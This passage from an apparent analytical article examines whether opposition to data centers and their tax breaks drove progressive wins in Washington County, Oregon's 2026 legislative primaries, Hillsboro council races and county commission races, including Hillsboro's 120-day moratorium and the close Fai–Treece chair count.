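Progressive voters in Oregon tend to return their ballots late, and Carpenter's race moved the same way, so the swing isn't good evidence that the last-minute advertisements changed anyone's mind.

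The electorate was also small. Muñoz's final lead of nearly 800 votes implies that about 14,000 people voted in the Democratic primary. In November 2022, when Sollman won the seat, almost 51,000 voted in the race.

### Carpenter and House District 27

Carpenter, an anesthesiologist, had challenged the incumbent, Ken Helm, in 2022. She had 39.5% of the vote to his 60.5% with about 90% counted, according to GameTimePA's *2022 Oregon State House* (2022). Helm did not run in 2026. He endorsed Ashley Hartmeier-Prigg, a Beaverton city councilor who also had support from many business people and several building trade unions. SEIU and the Democratic Socialists of America supported Carpenter. Each candidate raised about $200,000, so neither had the financial advantage that Sollman had over Muñoz.

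Hartmeier-Prigg led 52.4% to 47.2% on election night. By 21 May Carpenter was ahead by 435 votes, or 4.5 percentage points, and she went on to win.

Data centers were part of Carpenter's campaign, but they don't explain her win as readily as they explain Muñoz's. She joined Muñoz in an online petition against data center expansion and tax breaks, and Willamette Week later listed her among the primary winners who had made the issue central. But Hartmeier-Prigg had no bill like Senate Bill 1586 to defend, and she campaigned mostly on affordability and housing. Willamette Week's *WW's May 2026 Endorsements* (2026) focused its profile of the race mostly on health care, Carpenter's socialism and her experience. It mentioned data centers only when it guessed that the trade unions backing Hartmeier-Prigg hoped for construction work. When Carpenter declared victory, she described the contest as "between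 the 1% and the 99%", according to Willamette Week's *Myrna Muñoz Unseats Sen. Janeen Sollman in Key Democratic Primary* (2026).

Her improvement on 2022 doesn't measure the strength of the data center issue either, because open seats are easier to win than seats with an incumbent, and she was better known after three years on the Beaverton school board.

### The November results

Both women won easily in November, OPB reported. Muñoz's Republican opponent was Harold Hutchison, and Carpenter's was G. Mark Norman.

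After the May primaries, Democrats were strongly favored to win both seats. Registered Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than 11,000 in Muñoz's district, and Sollman had won it in 2022 by 55.5% to 44.4%, a margin of 5,659 votes, according to Washington County's *November 8, 2022 General Election* (2022). Democrats who had never mentioned data centers would probably have won both seats in 2026, so the primaries are much better evidence about the issue than the general election.

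### What the primary showed other candidates

The main lesson for candidates later in the year was that data centers could hurt an incumbent even where the technology industry was a major employer. Political consultants quickly drew that conclusion. One of them, Doug Moore, told Willamette Week that "thousands of candidates are tied to this issue". The Working Families Party, a left-wing group, had helped Muñoz. Its state director, Annie Naranjo-Rivera, said her side had been outspent two to one and could "absolutely do this again".

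The message also had a large potential audience. In an August poll by DHM Research, 71% of Oregonians felt negatively about data centers, and the feeling was stronger among Democrats, women and young people (Stapilus, 2026, *Will data centers be Oregon’s big political issue this fall?*). This dislike helps explain why a campaign with union money would advertise about data centers rather than strike pay, although it doesn't predict how someone will vote.

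The primary result doesn't show how well the message against data centers would have worked without the unions. Many Democratic lawmakers and consultants saw the result as retribution, and there was a precedent. In 2018, Shemia Fagan beat state senator Rod Monroe in a primary after he helped kill a bill to expand renters' rights. She had union support and raised nearly $350,000, about as much as Muñoz, in a race where data centers played no part. In 2020, a challenger with only partial union support, from two teachers' unions, lost badly to another Democratic senator.

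The closest comparison from 2026 is the race for House District 38, centered on the wealthy suburb of Lake Oswego. The incumbent, Daniel Nguyen, also sponsored Senate Bill 1586. His challenger, a teacher named John Wasielewski, criticized data centers and was backed by the Oregon Education Association. But Nguyen had voted for strike pay, and SEIU continued to support him. Nguyen won with more than 72% of the vote.

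Nguyen also sponsored the bill and did not struggle, which suggests that sponsorship alone was not enough to defeat a Democrat. But his district did not include the farmland, and his constituents did not live near Hillsboro's data centers. Sollman faced both a local fight over data centers and a united group of unions, so her defeat can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

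## Hillsboro: the building pause and the three council races

Two weeks after Sollman lost her primary, more than 200 people packed a Hillsboro City Council meeting about data centers. One of them shouted that her loss "should be a lesson to you guys". Before the end of July, the council voted unanimously to stop accepting applications to build data centers. In November, candidates who had campaigned against data center growth and corporate tax breaks won all three council seats on the ballot.

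The council had begun to reconsider before the primary. In April it asked staff to schedule a work session on pausing construction and changing the enterprise zone, according to the City of Hillsboro. Mayor Beach Pace then called a closed meeting for 26 May for the city attorney to advise councilors on the tax exemption applications and House Bill 4084. The city's *City Council Schedules Special Meeting to Get Legal Advice* (2026) announced both that meeting and the public session on 2 June. Before the public session, The Oregonian revealed that some of the tax breaks would run for decades.

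### The June meetings

Residents testified for about two hours of the 2 June meeting, which lasted more than four. They raised environmental worries, but Bartholomew reported that the council's inaction angered them most. City staff said they had no discretion to refuse an exemption to a company that met the rules. A resident, Nicole Cook, called this "a mentality that does not lend itself to a thriving society". Staff were describing their own powers, but the councilors Cook was addressing write the zone's local rules.

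Speakers wanted the council to declare an emergency, sue the state, raise taxes and fees on data centers, and pay for thorough studies of their effects. The council met again on 9 June, for five hours, and agreed on a list of options for staff to explore. The City of Hillsboro's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026) set out the main ones:

- a separate category for data centers in the land-use code, which classed them as "industrial services";
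- fewer zones where companies could build them, and closer review of their effects on utilities and the environment;
- the steps needed for a land-use moratorium;
- studies of their economic and environmental effects in Hillsboro;
- a fund, paid for by the community service fee, to help households with utility bills;
- a lobbying position on the state's wage floors, its review of applications and its rules for multi-phase exemptions.

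The speakers got their studies, and the council planned to lobby the state instead of suing it. They got less on fees. The council asked how the city should budget and spend the community service fee, but the list doesn't mention charging companies more. The proposed utility fund, however, would cover more than half of the area's households, those earning less than 110% of the area's median income.

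Pace missed both meetings. In June, activists wore green "Recall Beach Pace" shirts and called her a "data centrist", Willamette Week reported. They said they were "exploring" a recall and would decide after seeing how she responded.

Mayor Pace was on a family vacation that lasted more than a month. She had handed her duties to Council President Rob Harris, citing limited access to communications. Bartholomew (2026), in *Hillsboro mayor’s absence looms large in heated data center discussions*, quoted Councilor Olivia Alcaire, who thought Pace should have joined by video. Harris said Pace had planned the trip more than a year earlier and had previously missed only one meeting in eight years on the council. His account is good evidence that she didn't leave to avoid the protests. But the council didn't ask for the work session until April, so the city chose a date when she would be away.

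The third meeting, on 16 June, went worse. Data centers weren't on the agenda, but residents raised them. When one speaker, Simone Campbell, criticized social media posts by Harris and Councilor Cristian Salgado, Salgado began filming her on his phone and said he was streaming the meeting to his council page. Alcaire objected that councilors shouldn't taunt the audience, and Harris eventually ended the meeting early.

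The next day Councilor Elizabeth Case called for Salgado's censure and resignation. Harris did not call for either, but said Salgado "should evaluate his future on our city council". Alcaire wanted an outside expert to lead a discussion of what had gone wrong, because she feared that her colleagues would single Salgado out for being Latino. Salgado wrote on Facebook that residents had been insulting him and lying about him, and that "All I did was take out my phone and stream a public meeting." He stayed on the council and was the only one of the three councilors with expiring terms who ran to keep his seat.

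### The 120-day moratorium

Pace was back for the special meeting on 27 July, when the council adopted the land-use moratorium. The city gave the public one day's notice. Bartholomew reported that Pace said the short notice was meant to keep companies from rushing in applications before the moratorium began. Companies had already rushed to apply for tax exemptions in the spring, filing 17 applications ahead of the state's deadline. The moratorium was not a complete surprise, because the council had asked about one in public on 9 June and held another work session on data centers on 21 July.

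The moratorium covers new and expanded data centers that would be a "primary use" of their site. Under the resolution, as the City of Hillsboro summarized it, a data center is a primary use if it goes over any of these limits:

- 20% of the total floor area of the buildings on the site;
- 20% of the original construction value;
- 20%, or 20 megawatts, of the electrical capacity that the site has contracted or has available.

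Which of the two electrical limits a site reaches first depends on its capacity. A factory with 50 megawatts of capacity would reach the 20% limit first, at 10 megawatts, while one with 300 megawatts would first reach the fixed limit of 20 megawatts, about 7% of its capacity. Data centers use a lot of power in a small space, so some projects that would pass the floor-area test probably exceed the electrical limits.

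These limits partly address Harris's worry that, under Senate Bill 1586, a manufacturer could build a larger data center than it needs and rent out the rest. Unlike the bill, Hillsboro's moratorium caps the size of data centers that companies add to other facilities.

Projects that had already applied for land-use approval could go ahead. The city counted at least seven more sites under construction or in permitting, so data center construction would continue during the pause. A company with a tax exemption for a vacant site would have to wait if it hadn't yet applied to build there.

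The council also included large battery storage facilities in the pause. These facilities store electricity and release it when demand is high. A representative of Portland General Electric and several green energy advocates asked the council to leave them out. Adam Capage of Renewable Northwest, a clean energy group, said batteries already supported affordable and reliable power in Hillsboro. Harris and Salgado acknowledged that batteries and data centers are different but said the city needed time to study both and write rules for them. Residents wanted the pause partly because data centers use so much electricity, but it also held up equipment that makes the power supply more reliable.

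The City of Hillsboro moved staff from other work to finish the new rules in time, and warned that this might slow planned changes to its housing code.

### The case for the earlier approach

Most people who testified on 27 July supported the moratorium. The opponents included two business groups, the Washington County Chamber of Commerce and the Westside Economic Alliance, and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers.

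Jen Little, a vice president of the chamber, called data centers "critical infrastructure". She said the city should consider a moratorium only after it had finished its normal planning process, consulted the people affected and given the governor's advisory committee time to complete its work. The committee's recommendations were due by October. Waiting for them would have given the council more information, but it would also have let companies keep filing applications for at least two more months under rules the council already planned to tighten.

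In the spring, the City of Hillsboro had made a broader case for data centers. It described the enterprise zone as one of its few tools for supporting the local economy. It also argued that local manufacturers, biotechnology companies and hospitals increasingly depend on data processing, and that having it nearby can be very important. Dan Dias, the city's economic development director, told the 2 June meeting that most data centers in the Pacific Northwest serve the technology industry, much of which is in Hillsboro. By this reasoning, a data center with few workers may still help keep jobs at the companies that use it.

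The city also said the community service fee had helped support about 4,648 low-income and first-generation college students through one program at Portland Community College and more than 850 students through another. The money had also gone to a youth apprenticeship program in the Hillsboro schools and to training for small businesses.

These are real benefits, but the fee equals only part of the tax that companies avoid. Jim Scherzinger, a former director of the state's Legislative Revenue Office, doubted that Hillsboro needed the exemptions to attract data centers. He told Willamette Week that demand had become so strong that Oregon's land, water and lack of a sales tax should be enough. He thought communities like Hillsboro had benefited but might "have paid more than they needed to".

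Doug Moore, the political consultant who had said that thousands of candidates were tied to the issue, raised a different objection. He expected data centers to become even less popular but argued that they "have to go somewhere". If places like Hillsboro turn them away, he said, developers will look elsewhere, and the state's poorest regions could bear most of the harm. His argument supports statewide planning but gives Hillsboro little reason to keep its tax breaks.

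### The first code changes

In KLCC's radio interview *Just say no to data centers* (2026), Mike Rogoway, who covers technology for The Oregonian, called the moratorium a "180-degree reversal." He said it could lead to slower growth or to no more data centers at all. The city itself wanted to allow data centers "in strategic ways that benefit the community" and support local employers.

The draft code that the city published in August showed what this might mean. Hillsboro had allowed data centers in most industrial areas, in one commercial zone and in three mixed-use zones. Under the draft, as the City of Hillsboro explained in a public survey, companies could build stand-alone data centers only in two industrial zones, called Industrial Park and Industrial Sanctuary. The total acreage in each would have a cap:

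| Zone | Proposed cap | Existing and approved data centers | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Park | 215 acres | About 203 acres | 12 acres |
| Industrial Sanctuary | 310 acres | About 293 acres | 17 acres |
| Total | 525 acres | About 496 acres | 29 acres |

The caps would have allowed growth of about 6%. Hillsboro's 23 sites averaged about 25 acres each in July, so the land left under the caps could fit roughly one more typical site or a few small ones. These totals excluded Jackson East, an industrial area with its own limits.

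Under this draft, Hillsboro would keep almost everything it had already approved and accept very little more. But a cap on acres doesn't limit how much electricity a site uses or how much equipment a company installs there. Rules on matters such as building height were due in a second set of changes in 2027.

The draft would also have let businesses run smaller data centers as an accessory to their main work, perhaps with limits on type and size. The code would have defined and limited battery storage for the first time. Separately, the city planned to make data center developers confirm that utilities could serve a project before they applied to build it.

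The city moved quickly. It expected to release the draft only 24 hours before the Planning Commission, the appointed board that reviews code changes, discussed it on 12 August. The commission held its public hearing on 26 August, and the council's two readings were set for 15 September and 6 October. The city's survey stayed open until 6 September, so responses submitted after the commission's hearing could still reach the council.

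In October the council unanimously approved new zoning rules on where data centers and battery storage can go and how companies must seek approval, according to Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026). The article, credited only to staff, wrongly places the moratorium after this vote, though it also gives the correct date of 27 July. The timing of the zoning vote fits the city's published schedule. The council could have changed the acreage caps between the August draft and the final version.

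By late October, Hillsboro officials had embraced the effort to slow and regulate data centers, while local officials in eastern and central Oregon feared losing revenue, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

### The vote on extending the pause

The moratorium was due to expire on 24 November, three weeks after the election. Bartholomew wrote in July that it could be extended by another 120 days, while the city said six months, which matches the limit in state law.

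The council scheduled a vote for 17 November on extending the pause by up to six months. It had a reasonable case, because the law requires a city to show progress, and by then the council had changed the zoning code and started the studies, though it had not finished them or the second set of rules.

To hold the vote on 17 November, the city had to give the state 14 days' notice by 3 November, which was Election Day. The plan to extend the pause therefore came before the results and wasn't a response to them. The sitting councilors would vote on it, since the winners would not take office until January.

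It is unclear whether the extension passed. On 2 December the City of Hillsboro still stated on its website that the council "could extend" the moratorium, but this repeats the wording of the July announcement and may be out of date. If the council approved the full six months, the new councilors will inherit a moratorium that runs until late May 2027. If it didn't, companies have been able to apply since late November under the October zoning rules.

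### The candidates for the three seats

The council has six members besides the mayor, and three of those seats were on the ballot. Willamette Week reported that activists were planning in June to contest all three.

Two of the three races had no incumbent. Kipperlyn Sinclair gave up her Ward 2 seat to run for the county commission, and Alcaire, in Ward 3, had reached the limit of two consecutive terms. The third seat, in Ward 1, belonged to Salgado, who had been appointed to the council in 2025, according to the City of Hillsboro's *City Council Election Filing Period Begins July 6* (2026).

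Candidates could file from 6 July to 21 August, after the June meetings, and some may have waited until after the moratorium vote to decide whether to run. Nine people entered the three nonpartisan races. There was no primary to narrow the field, so a candidate could win in November with less than half the vote.

Diana Jackson, Karim Delgado and Dorian Russell called themselves the Seeds of Change candidates. They ran on a shared platform against large corporate tax breaks and "unfettered" data center development, with housing and affordability as their top priorities, according to Focal News' *Progressive Slate Wins All Three Hillsboro City Council Races* (2026). In a joint statement after the election, they said they had "loosely" adopted the name and shaken hands on supporting one another's campaigns.

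Diana Jackson works as a legal assistant at a nonprofit public defense firm and serves on the Planning Commission and the executive board of her union local. The home page of her campaign website, *Diana Jackson for Hillsboro City Council*, listed four priorities: affordable housing, land use, treatment for addiction and mental illness, and protection for immigrants under Hillsboro's sanctuary policy. It didn't mention data centers. The closest reference was her promise to protect farmland and the urban growth boundary and to build an economy "that doesn't depend on a single industry". In Hillsboro, that industry could be computer chips as easily as data centers.

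Farmland and the growth boundary had remained issues since the fight over Senate Bill 1586. Another issue was Hillsboro Airport, the second busiest in Oregon, where a New York company wanted to build hangars for private jets. The company had withdrawn the proposal by November, but people expected it to return. Jackson was the only member of the Planning Commission who had abstained when it voted to approve the hangars.

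Opponents of the hangars and of the data centers had a similar complaint, that the city gave wealthy companies what they wanted and residents got little in return. So a voter who cared mainly about the jets or rent could support the slate for much the same reason as one who cared about data centers.

Focal News described the slate's rivals as more moderate and "establishment-backed". This fits OPB's report that many progressives in the county faced candidates supported by chambers of commerce and public safety unions. Labor unions and progressive groups gave the progressives ample support, but organized labor was divided on data centers, and three unions had opposed the moratorium in July.

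The moratorium had also narrowed the difference between the two camps. Every sitting councilor, including Salgado, had voted for the pause, so a candidate couldn't stand out just by promising one. The camps probably differed more clearly on tax breaks. The moratorium did not affect the exemptions that city staff had approved in the spring, and the council had put off changes to its enterprise zone policy until 2027.

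### The results

All three Seeds of Change candidates won. OPB called their victories "decisive", and Focal News reported that each of them won "handily". In Ward 1, four candidates split the vote, and the tally on 10 November was:

| Candidate | Share of vote |
|---|---|
| Diana Jackson | 44.83% |
| Luis Garcia | 24.66% |
| Cristian Salgado (incumbent) | 16.09% |
| Sarah Marugg | 13.77% |

Jackson won without a majority, but a divided opposition doesn't easily explain the result. If every Salgado voter had chosen Garcia instead, Garcia would have had 40.75%, still about four points behind Jackson. To win, Garcia would also have needed votes from Marugg's supporters.

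More than five in six voters chose someone other than Salgado, a very poor result for an incumbent. This may not have been a judgment on the council's record on data centers, because Salgado was an unusual incumbent. He had held the seat for about a year without ever winning an election for it, and he had voted for the moratorium. He was also known for the June dispute, after which one colleague called for his resignation. That dispute began during public comment about data centers, so voters' views of the issue are hard to separate from their views of him.

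That objection applies less to Delgado and Russell, because neither faced an incumbent. Their wins suggest that the slate's appeal went beyond dislike of one councilor, although all three candidates also benefited from running in a year when the left did well nationally.

Delgado saw the result as a judgment on the city government, which he said "supports corporate interests for some of the richest companies in the world". By then the city had paused data center applications and restricted where companies could build. His criticism applies more to the tax breaks than to the council's land-use decisions after July.

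Critics of the progressives across the county told OPB that the winners lacked the experience to handle the region's biggest problems. That criticism applies less to Jackson because she already had a seat on the Planning Commission, which must hold a hearing before Hillsboro can change its data center rules again.

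## The county commission: a rejected pause and two close races

Five weeks after Hillsboro stopped accepting data center applications, the Washington County Commission decided not to do the same for the land it controls. District 1 commissioner Nafisa Fai had sought a countywide moratorium, but none of her colleagues supported it, according to OPB's *Nafisa Fai elected as Washington County chair following razor-thin race* (2026). Those colleagues included Pam Treece, her opponent in the race for chair. Fai won that race by 745 votes, and Hillsboro councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair won the District 4 seat by about two percentage points. Both had campaigned against data center tax breaks, but they won by smaller margins than the new Hillsboro councilors.

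### The moratorium the county turned down

At a work session on 25 August, commissioners discussed a temporary pause on new data centers in urban areas outside city limits, to give the county time to write rules about their effects on the environment and infrastructure. Commissioners wanted more facts and cited limits on staff time and the county's authority, according to a short meeting summary, Govly's *Washington County Board of Commissioners PM Worksession, part 2 08/25/26 (Part 2)* (2026). They postponed a decision to another session.

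On 1 September the commissioners decided against a formal moratorium, mainly because there was almost nowhere to apply it. Daily Tidings reported that 93% of the nearly 410,900 acres outside the county's cities was rural land closed to data centers, that the eight eligible parcels were already developed, and that nobody had applied to build a data center.

The commissioners agreed instead to draft a resolution acknowledging the public's concerns, and they called the result "a de facto moratorium". They could still reconsider later. The resolution they eventually passed went further, opposing large data centers outside the cities and the use of tax incentives to attract data centers, and supporting communities that had adopted moratoriums, according to KBND's *Washington County Data Centers Resolution*, a radio news item.

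Calling this a "de facto moratorium" was an overstatement. The county's land-use code had no specific rules for data centers, so the county would have had to approve any application to replace an existing building on one of the eight parcels with a data center, as long as it met the general criteria. A resolution doesn't change those criteria. The shortage of land was holding back construction and would have done so whatever the commissioners decided.

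A formal moratorium would have closed that gap temporarily. Because of the 45-day notice period, the pause could not have begun until mid-October even if the county had sent its notice on 1 September. The first 120 days would have ended in mid-February 2027. The moratorium would have protected against the redevelopment of eight occupied sites, but nobody had proposed redeveloping any of them.

The moratorium would also have been hard to justify legally, because compelling need is difficult to show with no applications and no vacant land. The commissioners could amend the land-use code without a moratorium if they wanted lasting protection for the eight parcels.

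The word "countywide" also suggests a broader pause than the commission could have ordered, because the pause would not have applied in Hillsboro or any other city. It also would not have canceled any of the tax exemptions that officials approved in the spring.

The best argument for Fai's position is that neighboring Clackamas County pursued a moratorium even though it had only one known data center, on the Siemens campus in Wilsonville, and no applications for another. OPB's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026) reported in August that the commissioners planned to vote on one, and by September the county had started the formal process. By contrast, Beaverton and Tigard made the same choice as Washington County. Beaverton passed a resolution supporting a ban but did not adopt a moratorium, and Tigard told its staff to stop work on the idea.

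The sentence about tax incentives was probably the more important part of the county's resolution. As co-sponsor of Hillsboro's enterprise zone, the county had already reviewed the 17 data center applications that spring, so its opposition came too late to affect them. The state's tax-break moratorium was also in force by September, so the commission was opposing incentives that the county couldn't offer at the time.

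The moratorium vote is therefore a better guide for voters to the commissioners' attitudes than to the practical effect a moratorium would have had. It did clearly separate Fai from Treece two months before the election. But Treece could point to the resolution as a partial answer, since the commission she sat on had now opposed large data centers and tax incentives for them.

### Fai and Treece

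Both candidates for chair had served on the commission for years. Treece won her District 2 seat in 2018, becoming the first person in more than 30 years to defeat an incumbent Washington County commissioner. She had started out as a teacher and later worked as an executive at the utility Pacific Power and at the Westside Economic Alliance, one of the two business groups that opposed Hillsboro's moratorium in July. Fai came to the United States as a refugee from Somalia and worked in public health. In 2020 she became the first person of color to win a seat on the commission, and voters reelected her in 2024.

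Treece led Fai by about four points in the first results of the May primary, but later ballots put Fai six points ahead. The final shares were 39% for Fai, 33% for Treece and 27% for Jenny Kamprath, a Republican, according to OPB.

Kamprath was eliminated after winning more than a quarter of the primary vote. Treece was the more natural second choice for Republicans, and her share of the vote rose by about 16 points between May and November, compared with about 11 for Fai. Many more people vote in November than in May, so these figures can't show how Kamprath's supporters voted, but they suggest that Fai's six-point lead in the primary was less secure than it looked.

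All four candidates in the two commission races called affordability a top priority, but they disagreed about how to improve it. Treece and Steve Callaway, Sinclair's opponent in District 4, said they would encourage economic growth and bring in jobs. According to OPB's *Pam Treece leading in race for Washington County Chair* (2026), Fai and Sinclair said they would put ordinary residents ahead of large corporations, some of which had just received tax breaks for data centers.

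Data centers were only part of Fai's campaign. The short description of her campaign website, *Nafisa Fai for Washington County Chair*, mentions affordable housing, transportation, safety and climate, but not data centers. After her victory, she told OPB she wanted to build more affordable and workforce housing, push back against federal immigration enforcement and lower utility costs. Many residents worry that data centers raise household electricity bills. But OPB's *Nafisa Fai now leading Pam Treece in Washington County Chair race* (2026) described opposition to data centers and their tax breaks as fuel for the progressives' campaigns, including hers.

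The two candidates' supporters divided along much the same lines as in Hillsboro:

| | Fai | Treece |
|---|---|---|
| Main endorsements | County Democratic Party, local public employee unions, Jane Fonda Climate PAC, former governor John Kitzhaber | Washington County Chamber of Commerce, local firefighters' and police unions, several mayors, the two other sitting commissioners |
| Raised from the May primary to 27 October | Just over $182,000 | More than $275,000 |
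| Largest contributions | $25,000 from AFSCME, a public employee union | $40,000 from Columbia Sportswear chief executive Tim Boyle; $25,000 each from the chamber and Las Vegas executive Jeff Swickard |

Treece raised about 50% more than Fai during the runoff. Nearly a third of her money came from three donors, none of them a data center company. The chamber had argued against Hillsboro's moratorium, but it represents many kinds of business, so its support for Treece doesn't show that the data center industry backed her.

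Her advantage was also smaller over the whole campaign. Each candidate raised about half a million dollars in cash and donated goods or services during the 2026 cycle, according to Focal News' *Nafisa Fai Wins Washington County Chair Race by 700 Votes* (2026). Unlike Myrna Muñoz in her Senate primary, Fai was not badly outspent.

### Harrington's resignation

Two weeks after the commission rejected the moratorium, an incident unrelated to data centers changed the race. At a work session on 15 September, Chair Kathryn Harrington raised her middle finger at Fai. Fai asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody answered, and Harrington resumed the previous conversation.

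The video doesn't make clear what provoked Harrington. She had been talking to Commissioner Jason Snider and had earlier asked Fai not to block her view of him. But her abusive behavior toward staff and commissioners was already well documented, and Fai had often been its target in public meetings, according to OPB's *‘A direct harm to Black, African and African American communities,’* (2026).

The strongest criticism came from other leaders of color, including state representative Travis Nelson and the Black Caucus of the state Democratic Party, who called on Harrington to resign. Some objected as much to the silence in the room as to the gesture. This was awkward for Treece, who had been at the meeting and hadn't visibly reacted. Harrington, who was not seeking another term, had also endorsed her and recently given her campaign $10,000. Treece said afterward that the behavior "cannot stand",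 renounced the endorsement and promised to return the money.

Harrington apologized to Fai through the news media. At first she planned to give up her duties as chair but stay on the commission while she focused on her mental health. The other commissioners said that if she stayed, they would take away her salary and make her attend meetings remotely. On 21 September she announced that she would resign effective 2 October, three months before the end of her term, according to OPB's *Washington County chair steps down after flipping off colleague* (2026). Vice Chair Jerry Willey took over running the meetings.

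The next day, state legislators, members of the regional Metro Council and officials from Hillsboro, Beaverton and other cities stood beside Fai at a press conference. She said the problem went beyond one person and criticized those who had gone along with a "culture of fear", according to OPB's *Washington County commissioner decries ‘culture of fear’ cultivated by recently resigned chair* (2026). This fitted her broader argument that the county needed to move beyond the status quo. Treece drew the opposite lesson, telling OPB that after so much chaos the county needed a "stable, experienced leader".

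The incident probably helped Fai, though no published poll measured its effect. It brought her public support from many elected officials and linked her opponent, through the endorsement and the donation, to an unpopular chair.

### The flag dispute

In October Fai, too, had to answer for something unrelated to county policy. On 10 October she spoke to young people at a community event in Minneapolis about hard work and building a life in America. Somali TV Minnesota's broadcast showed an American flag hanging upside down, often a sign of political protest, behind her and other speakers.

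The footage spread among conservatives outside Oregon. Fox News commentator Sean Hannity shared it, and Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace criticized the display, according to *Oregon Democrat accused of campaigning in front of upside down flag wins* (Gibbs, 2026).

The Oregon Journalism Project, a local news outlet, then made the dispute worse. On 19 October it published a story calling the footage a deepfake that right-wing accounts had circulated to make Fai look un-American. The story relied on a different video, in which the flag was the right way up. The outlet withdrew it a day later, after readers questioned the conflicting images and it obtained new ones confirming that the flag had been upside down. The outlet explained in its *Editor's Note, October 20* that a supporter of Fai's campaign had supplied the misleading video.

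That last detail was potentially more damaging than the flag. A speaker may not choose or notice the decorations behind her, but a false video from a supporter could make voters doubt the campaign's honesty. The retraction appeared exactly two weeks before Election Day, so the campaign had little time to move on. It doesn't establish who altered the video or whether Fai knew about it.

### The count

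Treece led by 4,870 votes in the first returns on election night. Over the next four weeks, Fai caught up and passed her:

| Results as of | Fai | Treece | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November, 8 p.m. | 47.3% | 51.8% | Treece by 4,870 |
| 10 November | 49.6% | 49.45% | Fai by 363 |
| 20 November | 49.69% | 49.38% | Fai by 699 |
| 30 November (certified) | | | Fai by 745 |

The percentages imply that officials had counted about 108,000 votes in the race by 8 p.m. on election night and about 225,000 by 20 November. Fai therefore won the votes counted later by nearly five points, after losing the earlier ones by four and a half. Late ballots had favored progressives in the May primaries too, so the swing doesn't mean that Fai gained support in the final days.

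Part of the delay came from problems with voters' signatures, which can take weeks to verify. On 10 November, thousands of ballots were still uncounted for this reason. Fai led by only 363 votes, so those ballots could have changed the winner.

State law requires an automatic recount when the gap between candidates is less than 0.2% of the vote, according to OPB's *Still neck-and-neck, Washington County chair's race may be headed for a recount* (2026). With about 225,000 votes, the threshold was roughly 450. Fai's lead on 10 November was small enough to require a recount, but by 20 November it had grown to about 0.31%. Her final lead of 745 votes was about 300 above that threshold. Treece conceded on 30 November, the day the county certified the results.

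If 373 of Fai's voters had chosen Treece instead, Treece would have won. The data center issue could easily have made that difference, but so could Harrington's gesture, the national swing toward Democrats or differences in turnout. In a race this close, an issue can decide the result even if it wasn't what most voters cared about.

Fai's share of the vote, just under half, was also modest compared with opposition to the tax breaks in polling. Brannan reported that 73% of Oregonians opposed tax breaks for data centers in the August poll by DHM Research. If opinion in the county was similar to opinion statewide, many people who disliked the tax breaks voted for Treece, either because other issues mattered more to them or because they didn't see her as defending the tax breaks.

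### Sinclair and Callaway

The District 4 race focused more directly on Hillsboro's record. The district runs from Hillsboro through Forest Grove, North Plains and Banks to the county's northwest corner. The two candidates to succeed Willey were Callaway, a former mayor of Hillsboro, and Sinclair, a sitting member of its city council.

Hillsboro ran its enterprise zone throughout Callaway's time as mayor, so he was easier to associate with the tax breaks than Treece was. Callaway's promise of growth and jobs also resembled the city's case for the zone. Sinclair, by contrast, was a plaintiff in the lawsuit against the county and the city she served over the 17 applications.

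As a councilor, Sinclair was also partly responsible for the city's policy. But by November she had voted for the moratorium and sued over the city's tax breaks, so voters who wanted change had a clear reason to prefer her.

Callaway led Sinclair by a few dozen votes on election night, 49.7% to 49.5%. By 10 November Sinclair led 50.7% to 48.5%, and Callaway conceded the next day, according to Focal News' *Kipperlyn Sinclair Wins Washington County District 4 Commissioner Race* (2026). Those figures were unofficial, since the county did not certify its results until the end of the month.

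Sinclair, whom the county Democratic Party had endorsed, credited a small campaign "powered by neighbors, not big money". She added that the county "doesn't come with a price tag", which fairly summarized the progressives' complaint about corporate tax breaks.

If data centers were the main issue, Sinclair should have done better than Fai, because her district included much of Hillsboro and her opponent, Callaway, had led the city. In the 10 November count, her share in the district was about one point higher than Fai's share across the county. That difference is small and could have other causes. For example, Sinclair hadn't been through the flag dispute, and Callaway hadn't received money from Harrington.

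The comparison may also understate how well Sinclair did. District 4 includes rural areas in the northwest of the county, and its outgoing commissioner was a Republican, so it was probably harder for a progressive to win votes there than in the county as a whole. Without precinct results, it isn't possible to tell whether she did best near the data centers or where Democrats usually do well.

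## Did control change hands, and were data centers the reason?

On 2 December 2026, two days after the county certified Fai's win, Street Roots ran Brannan's article under the headline "Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co". The headline contains three claims: progressives took control of the county, voters were angry about data centers, and their anger changed who won. Each needs its own evidence, because voters could have been angry about data centers but elected the same people for other reasons.

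### What changed hands

American reporters usually use "flipped" to mean that one party replaced the other. On the county commission, that had mostly happened before 2026. OPB reported that Republicans last held a majority six years earlier, and Willey's departure removes the last Republican. Democrats held both legislative seats before the election and kept them.

"Flip" is more accurate if it means a change of faction. Muñoz and Carpenter won seats that moderate Democrats had long held, though both effectively won in May. Progressives gained seats on the two local boards but did not clearly gain a majority.

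| Body | Start of 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| County commission (chair and four commissioners) | One Republican, Willey; Fai the only supporter of a moratorium | No Republicans; Fai as chair, Sinclair in District 4, District 1 vacant |
| Hillsboro council (mayor and six councilors) | Sinclair, Alcaire and Salgado in the three seats up for election | Jackson, Delgado and Russell in those seats |
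| Senate District 15 | Moderate Democrat, Sollman | Progressive Democrat, Muñoz |
| House District 27 | Democrat, Helm | Progressive Democrat, Carpenter |

Fai and Sinclair are two of the three votes needed for a majority on the commission. Jason Snider, who represents District 3, endorsed Treece and didn't support Fai's moratorium. The third vote would have to come from Snider, the new commissioner for District 2 (the seat Treece gave up to run for chair), or the person the commission appoints to Fai's old seat.

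In Hillsboro, the three Seeds of Change members will hold half of the six council seats, or three of seven counting the mayor's. They gained less than it seems, because Sinclair, who was already suing the city over its tax breaks, had held one of those seats. Jackson beat a sitting councilor, Salgado, although Focal News described all three seats as open. Fai and Sinclair were already in office and moved to different posts.

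The local Democratic Party counted 15 wins from 17 endorsements, and Fai's victory raised the total to 16. This tally shows how well the party chose or helped its candidates. It can't show who controls a board, because it leaves out every member who wasn't up for election.

Progressives gained ground on both local boards and won two legislative seats from the party's moderates. Street Roots was premature if by "flip" it meant that progressives had secured a majority on the commission or the council.

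### How angry voters were

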